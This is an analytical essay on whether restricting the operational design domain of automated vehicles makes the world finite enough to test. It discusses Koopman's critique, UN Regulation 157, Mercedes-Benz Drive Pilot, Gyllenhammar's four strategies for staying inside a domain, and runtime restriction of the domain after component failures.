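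The order of events adds to the problem. In October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. As Koopman and Widen (2024) describe it in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the robotaxi braked aggressively, hit her, stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled to the side of the road with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet, according to FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road*. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, but it was terrible here because of what had happened a few seconds earlier. This crash happened at night, but the same sequence could occur on the dry kilometre at noon.

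Even if a developer had a complete list of 20 kinds of event, there would be 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. Testing them would be a practical burden, but the number is finite and many of the sequences would call for the same behaviour. The domain stays open because of kinds of event that the developer has not listed.

### How much of the novelty matters

A domain can be open in principle and still be safe enough if events of new kinds are rare overall. Suppose a surprising event of some kind occurs once per 1,000 km. If there are 100 equally common kinds, a fleet that drives 10 million km will meet each kind about 100 times and can train on all of them. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, each occurs once per 100 million km. The same fleet will have missed about 90 per cent of them and will go on meeting a new one roughly every 1,100 km.

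Engineers call the second distribution heavy-tailed. Under the safety standard ISO 21448, developers should find and reduce unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. Koopman and Widen object that developers may not be able to finish this before deployment if the hazards are numerous and individually very rare. How much a restricted domain eases this problem on a given kilometre has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the definition of the ODD.

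In *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, Koopman expects another set of unusual situations to become regular problems with each tenfold increase in fleet size. At 100 cars, these include wet concrete and towed vehicles. At 1,000, he expects robotaxis to frequently fail in new situations that people get through, if clumsily.

### A finite set of responses

The best answer to Koopman and Fratrik is that nobody needs to list the situations, even though nobody can. A vehicle can respond to whatever is ahead of it in only a few ways, such as proceeding, passing, yielding or stopping. A rule that assigns one of these four responses to every situation sorts them into four classes, however many situations the kilometre produces. On this view, abstraction makes the domain finite, since the vehicle can stop for a wardrobe without identifying it.

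A short list of responses isn't enough for this, though. A true-or-false exam has only two answers, and its questions can still be about anything. The developer also needs measurements that suffice to pick the response. Write *φ(s)* for what the vehicle measures in situation *s*, for example the size, position and speed of anything that occupies the road ahead. A correct rule from measurements to responses exists only if, for any two situations *s* and *t*:

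if *φ(s)* = *φ(t)*, then *s* and *t* call for the same response.

An unknown solid obstacle meets this condition well. A fallen engine block, a wardrobe and a parade float all fill space that the vehicle can't enter. If the vehicle starts braking after half a second and decelerates at 5 m/s², it stops in about 18 metres from 40 km/h and about 60 metres from 80 km/h, whatever the object is. The speed limit in the ODD therefore protects against objects that nobody listed, provided that the sensors detect them far enough away. This is probably the most useful thing a restricted domain does about novelty.

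The sensors also have to tell solid obstacles from things that only look like them. Koopman and Fratrik's examples of false alarms include steel bridge joints, dust clouds and falling leaves. If engineers raise the detection threshold enough to stop the vehicle braking for leaves, it may hit a stationary car. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports TechCrunch's finding that sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury to people who test these vehicles.

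### Where the response depends on what the thing is

A plastic bag blowing across the lane can look as large as a box, but the vehicle should drive on if it meets the bag and stop or go round if it meets a box full of tools. A developer can handle this by accepting some unnecessary stops. If *p* is the probability that the object is solid, *C* the harm from hitting a solid one and *c* the harm from stopping, the vehicle should stop when *pC* > *c*. If a collision is a thousand times as harmful as a stop, the vehicle should stop whenever *p* exceeds 0.1 per cent, so it will stop for many bags. The method also needs a reliable estimate of *p* for objects missing from the training data, and Koopman notes that machine learning tends to be over-confident about those objects.

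Barrier tape is a harder case. Koopman and Widen point out that a vehicle might classify the yellow tape around an emergency scene as flimsy plastic that poses no collision threat. That is correct, but the tape also means "keep out", and robotaxis have dragged such tape down the street. A bag and a strip of tape are both thin plastic that a car could push aside, but they require opposite responses, so a rule that uses only size and solidity can't be right about both.

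A fire hose across the road forms a low ridge, much like a cable cover that cars may cross, but driving over a hose in use can damage it or interrupt the water supply. According to FreightWaves, San Francisco's fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, described robotaxis that ran over hoses and others that froze at emergency scenes for up to 30 minutes. Depending on what the hose is for and who is using it, the right response may be to stay back, or to leave if the vehicle is in the way of a fire engine. A firework is similar in that it is small enough to drive over. Entrepreneur, citing the *New York Times*, reports that at least two Waymo vehicles drove over exploding fireworks in San Francisco on 4 July 2026 and that one of them caught fire.

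When a person is directing traffic, any of the four responses may be right. Someone in the lane with an arm out may be hailing a taxi or holding back a queue of cars. Koopman and Fratrik's entry includes civilians who direct traffic, so the vehicle can't settle the question by looking for a uniform. An opinion article, Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), adds the example of a police officer waving traffic through against the signal. It calls on regulators to require rules for when a person with legitimate authority can override the vehicle's normal behaviour.

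Koopman describes two scenes that differ only slightly but require different behavior from the vehicle. Both contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In the first, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the vehicle should stop, let the person cross, and go. In the second, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, and the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

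A developer can fix known failures by enlarging *φ* to include whether a strip of plastic is barrier tape, whether a ridge is a hose and whether a pole is fixed to the ground. But the measurements then include kinds of thing, so the developer must again ask whether the list of kinds is complete. The abstraction works for things that matter only as obstacles, but fails for things whose meaning or authority matters.

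### Stopping and asking for help

One way to keep the set finite is to make the vehicle stop by default whenever it is unsure. *Supporting Safe Decision Making* says that a maximally conservative design might avoid the uncertainty about the ODD's boundaries, but would reduce mobility. Stopping can also put other people at risk. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 incidents of robotaxi interference, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. Koopman and Widen, who cite these figures, note that none of the incidents definitively led to harm to a person. They object that a vehicle can lower its own crash risk by standing still while raising the risk for someone waiting for an ambulance.

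By July 2026 NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, had written to developers that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and that failure to detect and respond to them is a "functional insufficiency". ISO 21448 uses the same term for gaps in a specification and for technical limitations that lead to hazardous behaviour. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the letter cited vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to recognise flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A developer could have listed all of these situations and objects in advance, and flares and cones are familiar, so some of these failures are evidence against the quality of the systems more than against the idea of a finite domain.

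The other rescue is to add a response in which the vehicle requests help from a human. A remote assistant can interpret a hose or a gesture, so this response covers every situation that the vehicle flags. Koopman thinks this is how the industry actually deals with edge cases, and that by adopting it companies have admitted they can't train on them all. He sets four conditions for doing this safely. The vehicle has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what led up to it, and have enough time and control to resolve it. The company also has to keep dangerous mistakes by assistants rare through training and monitoring, because the vehicle often can't detect them.

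Remote assistants do make mistakes. In his slides, Koopman describes a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that queried an assistant in Michigan in January 2026 about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the robotaxi drove past the stopped bus, as three human drivers had. In a podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he describes a case in which an assistant said a red light was green, and a moped rider crashed while trying to avoid the robotaxi.

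The more basic difficulty for the finite-response argument is that the vehicle must know when to ask for help. Asking keeps the set of responses finite only if the vehicle can detect that its usual rule doesn't apply, and an unfamiliar arrangement of familiar things may give no sign of that. For example, a vehicle that detects a man, a dog and a clear gap between them has no obvious reason to ask for help.

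### Koopman's later position and the disagreement

By 2024 Koopman had moved from listing what an ODD leaves out to questioning the ODD's place in safety arguments. A safety case is usually defined as an argument that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment", a definition that the standard UL 4600 takes from British defence practice. Koopman and Widen drop the environment from their proposed definition. They require acceptable safety in whatever environment the system actually encounters, even if the system achieves it by recognising that it has exceeded its limits and responding. Older definitions could rely on a human operator to enforce those limits, such as a pilot who stays out of extreme weather. Without a driver, somebody or something else has to enforce them. Under the proposed definition, a developer could still use an ODD to design the vehicle, but the safety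 argument would also have to cover what happens outside that domain.

The main opposing evidence comes from crash statistics. Streetsblog USA cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers; Engadget gives roughly 65 per cent. Waymo claims 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes. If these figures hold up, vehicles can drive well on open streets without anyone having listed what happens there. The figures would then support a statistical bound on risk rather than a finite list of situations. Crash counts also leave out incidents such as blocking a fire engine. Koopman discussed the limits of such figures in September 2026 on another podcast, Center for Auto Safety's *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman*. According to the episode's summary, past performance doesn't prove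 safety at massive scale or in new cities.

A reader of Koopman's scaling essay replied that he counts every robotaxi mishap but treats the human drivers that robotaxis replace as neutral, even though people also do many strange and damaging things that never appear in fatality figures. The criticism of the comparison with humans is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about lists, because humans don't drive from a complete list either.

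The wider dispute is whether anyone has to handle the whole tail of rare cases. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a forum post, argues that a high-dimensional world has exponentially many corner cases, so fixing them one at a time never brings failures close to zero. A commenter answered that large technology companies release buggy software, fix it as problems appear, and still create a lot of value. Another replied that such software doesn't need to be highly reliable, but a car does.

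For Koopman, developers need to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks that is easily a decade away, if it can be done at all. He also claims that robotaxis aren't yet viable without remote assistants, but only "outside of highly constrained operational limits", which leaves an exception for tightly restricted domains.

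## Automated driving in motorway traffic jams under UN Regulation 157

The motorway traffic jam is a natural public-road test of Koopman's exception for tightly restricted domains. Every vehicle travels slowly in the same direction, a barrier keeps oncoming traffic away, and a licensed driver sits at the wheel. If restricting the domain makes the world finite anywhere outside a fenced track, it should do so here.

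UN Regulation 157 lets national authorities approve cars that drive themselves in motorway traffic jams. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed for long periods without driver input. According to United Nations treaty records, the regulation is dated 24 June 2020, entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States. The first version, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union, allowed only passenger cars and speeds up to 60 km/h. The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect on 4 January 2023 and raised the limit to 130 km/h.

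### What the road and the speed limit remove

A driver can activate the system only on a road that bans pedestrians and cyclists and has, by design, a physical barrier that separates the two directions of traffic and stops vehicles from cutting across the car's path. These rules exclude zebra crossings, roundabouts, parked vans and turns across oncoming traffic. A child is also unlikely to run after a ball on a motorway, because that happens on streets with houses.

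The separation is a physical barrier, like the one around an airport people mover, but it protects the vehicle on one side only. The ban on pedestrians is only a law, so it doesn't keep a driver from getting out of a broken-down car, and road workers and police officers have jobs to do on the carriageway. The drafters allowed for this by including approval tests with one pedestrian dummy standing in the lane and another crossing it at 5 km/h.

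The speed limit helps the car deal with hazards that the other restrictions don't exclude. The UN regulation requires sensors that detect road users at least 46 metres ahead for a top speed of 60 km/h, and at least 150 metres ahead for 130 km/h. Both distances are based on braking at 5 m/s². At that rate, a car needs about 28 metres to stop from 60 km/h, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds, to react. From 130 km/h it needs about 130 metres, which leaves 20 metres, or about half a second. A car travelling at 130 km/h also has 4.7 times as much kinetic energy to carry into a collision.

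Within this range, the system must stop for a stationary vehicle or road user, or for a blocked lane, whatever is blocking it. This legal requirement applies the argument from a finite set of responses to the objects for which that argument works best.

The regulation also includes a test for false alarms, in which the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a "passable object", meaning one it can drive over without unreasonable risk, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The manufacturer has to find which measurements distinguish a small branch from a steel bar of the same size.

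### Planned and unplanned events

When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. What it must do depends on whether the reason was known beforehand.

A planned event is one known in advance, for example when the driver switches the system on. The regulation's example is a highway exit. The system must issue the demand early enough that, if the driver doesn't respond, the car can stop before it reaches the event. It must wait at least ten seconds for the driver before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, an automatic stop with a target deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². At a steady 60 km/h, the car covers 167 metres in ten seconds and another 35 metres while stopping, so the demand has to come at least 200 metres before the exit. At 130 km/h the distance is about 525 metres. A map can easily show an exit that far ahead. The car can therefore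 avoid leaving its domain at planned events, which is the more general aim of Gyllenhammar's strategies.

An unplanned event is unknown in advance but "assumed as very likely in happening". The examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency or police vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The system must issue the demand as soon as it detects such an event.

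All five examples can happen on a road that meets every condition for activation. The most restrictive rules for a public road therefore provide for conditions that change without warning inside the permitted domain. The words "may include" introduce the examples, so the list isn't closed. It also leaves out unforeseen events that few people would call very likely, such as meeting a wrong-way driver. These come under the general duty to "manage all situations including failures".

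The driver cannot take over in time to handle the most sudden of these events. A car at 60 km/h covers 46 metres in 2.8 seconds. If a crate falls off a truck 46 metres ahead, the car will have stopped or hit it long before the driver's ten seconds to take over have passed. The system has to respond on its own with an emergency manoeuvre, which it may start at any time. Handing over works for events that develop slowly or that the car can wait out, such as thickening fog or a police officer closing a lane.

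Because a car needs some ability beyond its ODD, the regulation defines a separate "boundary of functional operation", the physical limits within which the system can drive, including while it hands over or comes to a stop. Manufacturers have to state their system's limits, explain what happens when the car reaches the edge of the ODD, and declare the types of situation that lead to a transition demand. An authority can test the declared types, but the regulation requires the system to recognise *all* situations in which it needs to hand over, and testing the declared types cannot show that it does.

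The system's operation also depends on the driver. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available, using at least two signs such as blinking, eye closure or deliberate movement. These signs can be up to 30 seconds old. A warning may then run for 15 seconds before the transition demand, and the demand lasts at least ten more seconds before the car begins to stop. Nearly a minute can therefore pass between a driver's last sign of alertness and the start of the stop. The system is driving throughout, so this delay is tolerable only if the system can drive safely without the driver's help for that long.

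### What a competent driver could have prevented

In dense traffic, the commonest surprise is probably another vehicle moving into the gap ahead. Regulation 157 doesn't require the system to avoid every resulting collision, since a van can swerve in so close that nothing could stop in time. Instead it sets a threshold. The rule applies if the other vehicle is slower and keeps its speed, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision whenever

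TTC > *v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the difference in speed and TTC is the time to collision, the gap divided by *v*. The clock starts when the intruding vehicle's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by *v* shows where the formula comes from. The gap has to exceed *v*²/12, the distance needed to lose the speed difference at 6 m/s², plus the distance closed in 0.35 seconds.

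Suppose the car is doing 50 km/h and a van pulls in ahead at 30 km/h. The speed difference is 5.6 m/s, so the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the van's rear bumper is six metres ahead, a collision is a failure. At three metres, this rule doesn't require the system to avoid a collision, although the system must still avoid any collision that it safely can.

Such thresholds rest on a broader standard, that of a competent and careful human driver. An annex to the United Nations text offers two models of this driver as guidance. In the simpler one, the driver notices a cut-in once the other vehicle is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and reaches a deceleration of 0.774 g after a further 0.6 seconds. A crash counts as preventable if this simulated driver would have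 avoided it. In the second model, the driver anticipates trouble and brakes gently at first, in proportion to the risk. The drafters expected automated systems to prevent some crashes that a human couldn't.

Authorities apply the models to three scenarios: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead swerves away and reveals something stationary, or the vehicle ahead brakes hard. In simulations of hard braking with the first model, the driver could avoid every collision when the car kept a two-second gap.

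This is the strongest support for the coverage premise so far. There are infinitely many possible cut-ins, but a few numbers describe each one, and testers can learn about easier cases from harder ones. A car that stops in time with a five-metre gap should also do so with ten metres, provided it detects the other vehicle equally well. A test team can therefore concentrate on cases near the threshold, and the authority has to include some in the difficult range. The condition about detection matters because a sensor may not detect a low trailer as readily as a saloon car. The regulation permits test vehicles with poor radar signatures, such as very small or plastic-bodied ones, but testers can't try every shape that might cut in.

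For conditions that the regulation doesn't specify, the system must reduce risk at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. Neither model covers these conditions. A careful driver who sees people waving from the hard shoulder slows down because those people may have seen a crash ahead. The models represent the driver's reaction time and braking, but not the ability to infer danger from people waving.

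The authority may also assess scenarios that "may or may not be part of the ODD", including traffic lights, faded markings, a wrong-way driver and emergency personnel directing traffic. It can accept documents or simulations instead of a track test. The manufacturer must also show that the system won't increase overall risk compared with manually driven vehicles, which is a statistical claim.

### Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot

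Mercedes-Benz (2021) announced on 9 December that Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority had approved Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system to meet Regulation 157. It could drive at up to 60 km/h in dense traffic on suitable motorway sections. The driver could then read, shop online or watch a film, but had to remain ready to take over. The company offered it on 13,191 kilometres of German motorway, so speed and traffic limited its use more than geography did.

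Mercedes-Benz added sensors to its existing driver assistance, several of them matched to particular reasons for handing over.

| What the car has to know | How Drive Pilot checks | What can escape the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether it is on a suitable road | precise positioning, matched against a high-definition map and data from lidar (laser ranging), cameras, radar and ultrasound | changes to the road since the last map update |
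| Roadworks and accidents ahead | reports sent to the map over a data connection | anything nobody has reported yet |
| Emergency vehicles | a camera in the rear window, and microphones | a vehicle hidden by a lorry with its siren off |
| A wet road | a wetness sensor in the wheel well | a wet patch that begins further ahead |
| The road's course at night or in snow | map data that supplement the camera | people and objects, which aren't on a map |

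The wetness sensor is a sensible solution because rainfall is hard to measure from a moving car. It presumably responds to water thrown up by the tyre, which can be detected immediately and is more relevant to braking than the rainfall rate. Georges Massing, the company's vice-president for automated driving, told the map supplier HERE that the map "acts like another sensor" because it supplements the camera where visibility is poor.

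The map can also turn an unplanned event into a planned one, because Regulation 157 distinguishes the two by whether the car knows about the event in advance, not by the kind of event. If someone has reported a closed lane, a car with a data connection can hand control back to the driver well before reaching it. The first car to reach an unreported closure has to detect it with its own sensors.

The regulation gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. That minimum doesn't bind the American version of Drive Pilot, because the United States isn't a party to the underlying UN agreement. *Germany allows Mercedes to drive autonomously up to 95 kph* (newmobility.news, 2024) reports that the system has been permitted on US highways at up to 40 mph since January 2023. A permit from the California DMV covers highways in the Bay Area, the Central Valley,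 Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego, plus Interstate 15 towards Nevada, which has also approved the system. California requires manufacturers to identify the ODD and describe any "commonly occurring restricted conditions" in which the vehicle can't operate. They don't have to describe rare conditions, which the UN definition of an unplanned event also excludes.

In December 2024, after TÜV Rheinland tested the system, the German authority approved an update that raised the limit to 95 km/h (*Mercedes-Benz receives approval for highly automated driving up to 95 km/h*, 2024). According to Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024), prices started at 5,950 euros for the S-Class and the electric EQS, and sales of the new version were to start in early 2025. Those plans don't establish whether the system was still on sale in 2026.

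### Usable time and the events that remain

The original 60 km/h limit greatly restricted when the system could be used. If a driver covers 50 km of motorway at 120 km/h and then 10 km of traffic jam at 30 km/h, the journey lasts 45 minutes, and the system can drive for at most 20 of them. On a day without a jam, it can't drive at all. The 95 km/h version could in principle drive the whole journey if the driver accepted a lower speed on the open stretch, which would add about seven minutes. This creates commercial pressure for higher speeds, which remove much of what made the traffic jam a good case for a restricted domain.

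In a traffic jam, a car that stops in its lane behaves like the cars around it, but the same stop is dangerous on a fast motorway. UN Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only if the system can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. The safe response then depends on the system assessing traffic in a second lane, possibly in the same conditions that triggered the manoeuvre.

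The requirements for protecting pedestrians also changed. Under the first version, the system had to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian crossing in front of it at up to 5 km/h, whatever its own operating speed. The amended version keeps this requirement when the system is driving at up to 60 km/h. Above that speed, the system need only "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". For a vehicle coming the wrong way, the aim at any speed is to mitigate the effects. A wrong-way driver can build up speed more easily on an open motorway than in a full jam, where there is little room.

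Debris is the clearest case. Suppose the car ahead hides a fallen wheel and swerves around it at the last moment. At 60 km/h the minimum gap is 26.7 metres, so the wheel appears about 31 metres ahead, counting the length of the other car. If the automated car reacts in half a second, it has to brake at about 6 m/s², which is hard but possible on a dry road. At 130 km/h, with a two-second gap, it would have to brake at about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. It must then steer around the wheel, if the next lane is free, or hit it. The lower speed limit doesn't change the kinds of object that can fall off a truck, but it lets the car stop in time for most of them.

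## Gyllenhammar's four strategies for keeping a vehicle inside its domain

If a developer has tested a vehicle only on dry roads, the tests provide little evidence of how it will drive once rain starts. The safety argument must therefore also claim that the vehicle won't be driving then. In *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation*, Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues (2020) use the ODD to limit the scope of both the safety case and the testing. They hold that the safety case is incomplete until it shows that the vehicle will not exit the ODD, and they offer four generic strategies for showing this.

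The paper came out of a Swedish research project whose partners included Volvo Cars and several suppliers. The project's public report, *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020), explains the strategies and the method around them. The project assumed automation at Level 4 or above, so the safety of its vehicles can't depend on a driver taking over, as it partly does under Regulation 157.

### From use cases to strategies

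The method starts from a use case, which is a job for the vehicle. In the project's truck example, a driver takes a truck out of a terminal and, once on the highway, asks the automated system to take over. The system accepts if it can drive there. It then monitors whether the truck will remain in its ODD, and starts a handover when an obstacle or the weather is about to put the truck outside it. If the driver doesn't take over, the truck stops in its lane.

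Each use case comes with operating conditions. Internal conditions concern the system and its user, such as a maximum speed or the time a user needs to take back control. External conditions concern the surroundings, and developers generally have to model and estimate them. The ODD must include every operating condition that the use case requires. Unlike picking attributes from a taxonomy, this approach bases the ODD's contents on the use case and lets a developer see whether a vehicle with that ODD could do anything useful.

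The four strategies for staying inside are:

1. Feature definition (strategy I): the developer builds the limit into the system. Warg's example is a maximum speed of 60 km/h, which needs no trigger during the drive.
2. Mission check (strategy II): the system checks the condition before it accepts a mission and takes control.
3. Static definition (strategy III): the developer fixes the condition in advance. A boundary on a map or a timetable of permitted hours would fit here.
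4. Runtime measurement (strategy IV): sensors measure the condition while the vehicle drives.

The strategies differ in how much they rely on perception. A vehicle that can't command more than 60 km/h doesn't need perception to stay under that limit, unless there is a fault. A mission check can use any information available at the depot, but that information becomes outdated on a long trip. Runtime measurement is the only strategy that responds to a change nobody predicted, but it depends on sensors that the change may impair. A sensible developer would use it only for conditions the other strategies can't handle.

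### Six conditions for a delivery van

Suppose a driverless van delivers parcels in a town at up to 40 km/h, by day, in no more than light rain. As an illustration, the table assigns six conditions to the strategies.

| Condition | Strategy | What the check needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geofence | II for the planned route, III during the trip | a map and the van's position |
| Daylight | II and III | a clock and a table of sunset times |
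| Rainfall | II before departure, IV on the road | a forecast, then a measurement |
| Road ice | II, with IV as a backstop | a forecast with a wide margin |
| Closed road | II if someone has reported it, otherwise IV | a current map, or recognition of the closure |
| Crossing animal | none of the four | a statistical claim about exposure, and recognition when the animal appears |

The geofence is the easiest. If the van's position is accurate to within two metres, the developer can draw the working boundary a little over two metres inside the approved one, and the route planner can reject any trip that crosses it. The NDS Association's map data standard already has an attribute that attaches permission for automated driving to individual map features. The permission can depend on the time of day, so a motorway function, for example, can be limited to off-peak hours.

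Daylight can be just as easy to check, depending on how the developer words the attribute. If the ODD requires driving between sunrise and sunset, a clock is enough, and a 50-minute round must start at least 50 minutes before sunset. If the ODD requires a minimum level of illumination, a thunderstorm at noon can take the van outside the ODD, so the van needs a light sensor.

A forecast reduces the number of times the van meets heavy rain, but not to zero. If each round has a 5 per cent chance of heavy rain and the firm runs 20 rounds a day, it should expect heavy rain on an average of one round a day. An operator can apply a weather limit to a whole fleet at once, though a local shower may start before the operator does so. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021) proposes forecasting ODD variables during the drive as well, with models as simple as a random walk plus noise.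 The system issues a warning at one probability threshold and a critical alert at a higher one. It can also alert the driver when a tracked variable takes a value that was very unlikely under the forecast.

Even a prompt measurement of rain comes after the rain has started. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* examines a vehicle following another when the conditions change. With a reaction time *t*, a common speed *v*, and decelerations *a* for the van and *b* for the car ahead, a simple physical model requires a gap of

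*vt* + *v*²/2*a* − *v*²/2*b*

Suppose the van and the car ahead are both travelling at 40 km/h, and the van takes half a second to respond. If the van can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road and the car at 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 8.1 metres. If rain lowers these figures to 4 and 6 m/s², the minimum rises to 10.7 metres, so a van keeping the dry minimum is now more than 2.5 metres too close. Fraunhofer's researchers derive thresholds for the remaining braking capacity and for the time needed to become safe again, and use them to decide whether the vehicle may continue or must start a minimal risk manoeuvre.

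The van might detect ice only when a wheel slips on it. The developer can replace ice with a condition that is easier to check reliably, for example by refusing missions whenever the air temperature has been below 4 °C since the previous evening. If the town has 90 such days a year and ice on only ten of them, the van loses 80 days on which it could have worked. The rule also misses ice with other causes, such as crushed ice that a fishmonger tips into the gutter in June.

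As with Drive Pilot, the map can account for a road closure that somebody has reported. According to CEDR, an association of European road authorities, its members today support automated driving mainly by providing advance information from beyond the range of a vehicle's sensors. But residents who close their street for a party with a row of wheelie bins may not tell any authority. The van then has to work out that the bins are a barrier, even though the same bins don't mark a closure on collection day.

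Restricting where and when the van drives doesn't reliably keep deer out of its path. The developer could write "no animals on the road" into the ODD, but the van would detect that it had left the ODD only when the deer was already in front of it. It makes more sense to leave animals inside the domain and estimate how often they run out. If a deer runs out dangerously close to the van once per 100,000 km, and the developer accepts one resulting collision per 10 million km, the van has to avoid a collision in 99 of every 100 encounters. If it can't do so at 40 km/h, it has to drive more slowly where deer are common.

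This approach is called precautionary safety. In *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues (2026) tested a version of it in simulation with a jaywalking pedestrian and a vehicle following behind. The following vehicle matters because braking hard for the pedestrian can cause a rear-end collision.

### A domain that shrinks when components fail

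The van's permitted domain can also change while the street and the weather stay the same. If a sensor fails, the van may no longer cope with conditions it could handle a second earlier. For this situation, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, proposed a restricted operational domain, which is the part of the ODD that remains safe with the vehicle's remaining capabilities.

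Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, describe the chain of components. Suppose the van's forward lidar fails at 40 km/h in light rain:

1. A system health monitor detects the failure and passes it on.
2. The domain manager works out the restrictions that follow. It might exclude rain and lower the top speed to 25 km/h.
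3. The domain monitor compares the van's current operation with the restricted domain and finds that both the speed and the rain now violate it.
4. The system supervisor selects a mode of operation. The van can correct its speed by braking, but it can't stop the rain, so the supervisor orders a minimal risk manoeuvre.

On a dry day, the same van could have continued at 25 km/h, which is the advantage over a design that stops for every fault. In his University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell (2018) aims to keep as much functionality as a failure allows, and includes a proof-of-concept implementation.

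Colwell and colleagues left the driving software's use of the monitoring results to future work. Nolte and colleagues want these results to influence ordinary driving decisions. For example, a vehicle that can't sense what is behind it should avoid changing lanes but may still be able to drive straight across a junction. The vehicle may then take an action only if both its surroundings and its own condition permit it. Because such decisions can take seconds, Nolte and colleagues think a separate, faster fallback may be needed for critical errors.

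The response may also have to vary with the fault. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) see a need for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions. A van that has lost its lidar may still be able to pull over to the kerb, while one that has lost its steering can only brake where it is.

Nolte and colleagues also criticise the 2020 paper's category of internal operating conditions, since they can't see what it covers beyond the system's own state and properties. The disagreement affects how failures are counted in a safety case. If the ODD includes a working lidar as a condition, a lidar failure is an ODD exit, but if the ODD describes only the surroundings, the failure happens inside the ODD and the evidence about driving there has to cover it.

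Health monitoring is mostly a closed problem for the van's components, because the manufacturer has a list of them and can design a test for each. It is much less closed for the functions those components perform. For example, a neural network may misread sharp pictures from the camera even though every hardware test passes.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes how an undetected loss might leave a system able to drive but unable to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Nothing looks wrong until the next failure, when the vehicle has no assured way to reach a safe state. Sharp limits cause a smaller problem. If a system's domain ends at a communication delay of 250 milliseconds and the delay hovers around that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary many times unnoticed. A lower threshold for re-entry, say 200 milliseconds, would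 reduce the switching once the system measures the delay reliably.

### Checking membership without recognising anything

The van can check whether it is inside its geofence by comparing its position with a boundary. This doesn't require identifying objects in the street, so a wardrobe in the road doesn't affect the result. Nor does the van need to identify objects to check the time or to reject a route over a bridge with a weight limit. For these parts of the boundary, the detection premise holds even if the open-world argument goes unanswered, because the vehicle doesn't have to determine whether it has met a new kind of thing.

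This is a substantial point in favour of a restricted domain, and it helps explain why the reply sounds so convincing. The reply's usual examples are mountain passes, motorways and night-time driving, all of which a vehicle can avoid using a map or a clock. The reply would sound much weaker if its examples were fog, an improvised road closure or a person directing traffic.

The checks can still go wrong because tall buildings disturb satellite positioning and maps go out of date. But engineers can compare independent estimates of position and stop the van when the estimates differ by more than a set distance. They know they are measuring position, so they can at least state how wrong an estimate may be, which nobody can do for "anything else that might matter".

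### The conditions that nobody named

All four strategies start from a condition that somebody has named. None would have kept the van away from the fishmonger's ice unless a developer had thought of ice in June. Shakeri (2024) raises a similar objection in slides for the German Aerospace Center. He asks "What about unknowns?" and warns against defining the operational domain by adding up sets of current operating conditions, because the result contains only what is already known.

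The Swedish project's answer relies on the model of the use case, which, according to Warg, has to cover the use case exhaustively. Warg says that developers can argue the model is "adequately complete" if they base it on a representative set of data. This is a statistical claim, and representative data are hard to collect. Suppose some condition is present on one delivery day in 1,000, independently of the other days. A year's record of 300 days has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. For a 95 per cent chance of recording it at least once, the firm needs about ten years. Running ten vans in the same town helps little if the condition affects the whole town on the same day, as weather and festivals do.

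The project's other answer is to list harms instead of situations. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, 2020) presents this method. A risk norm sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injury, severe injury and death. Developers then sort incidents into types, each of which may contribute to several classes, and set a safety goal for each type. In his project report, Warg considers enumerating operational situations for this purpose both intractable and unnecessary. The list of incident types can be complete by definition, because its last type can cover all incidents that fit nowhere else.

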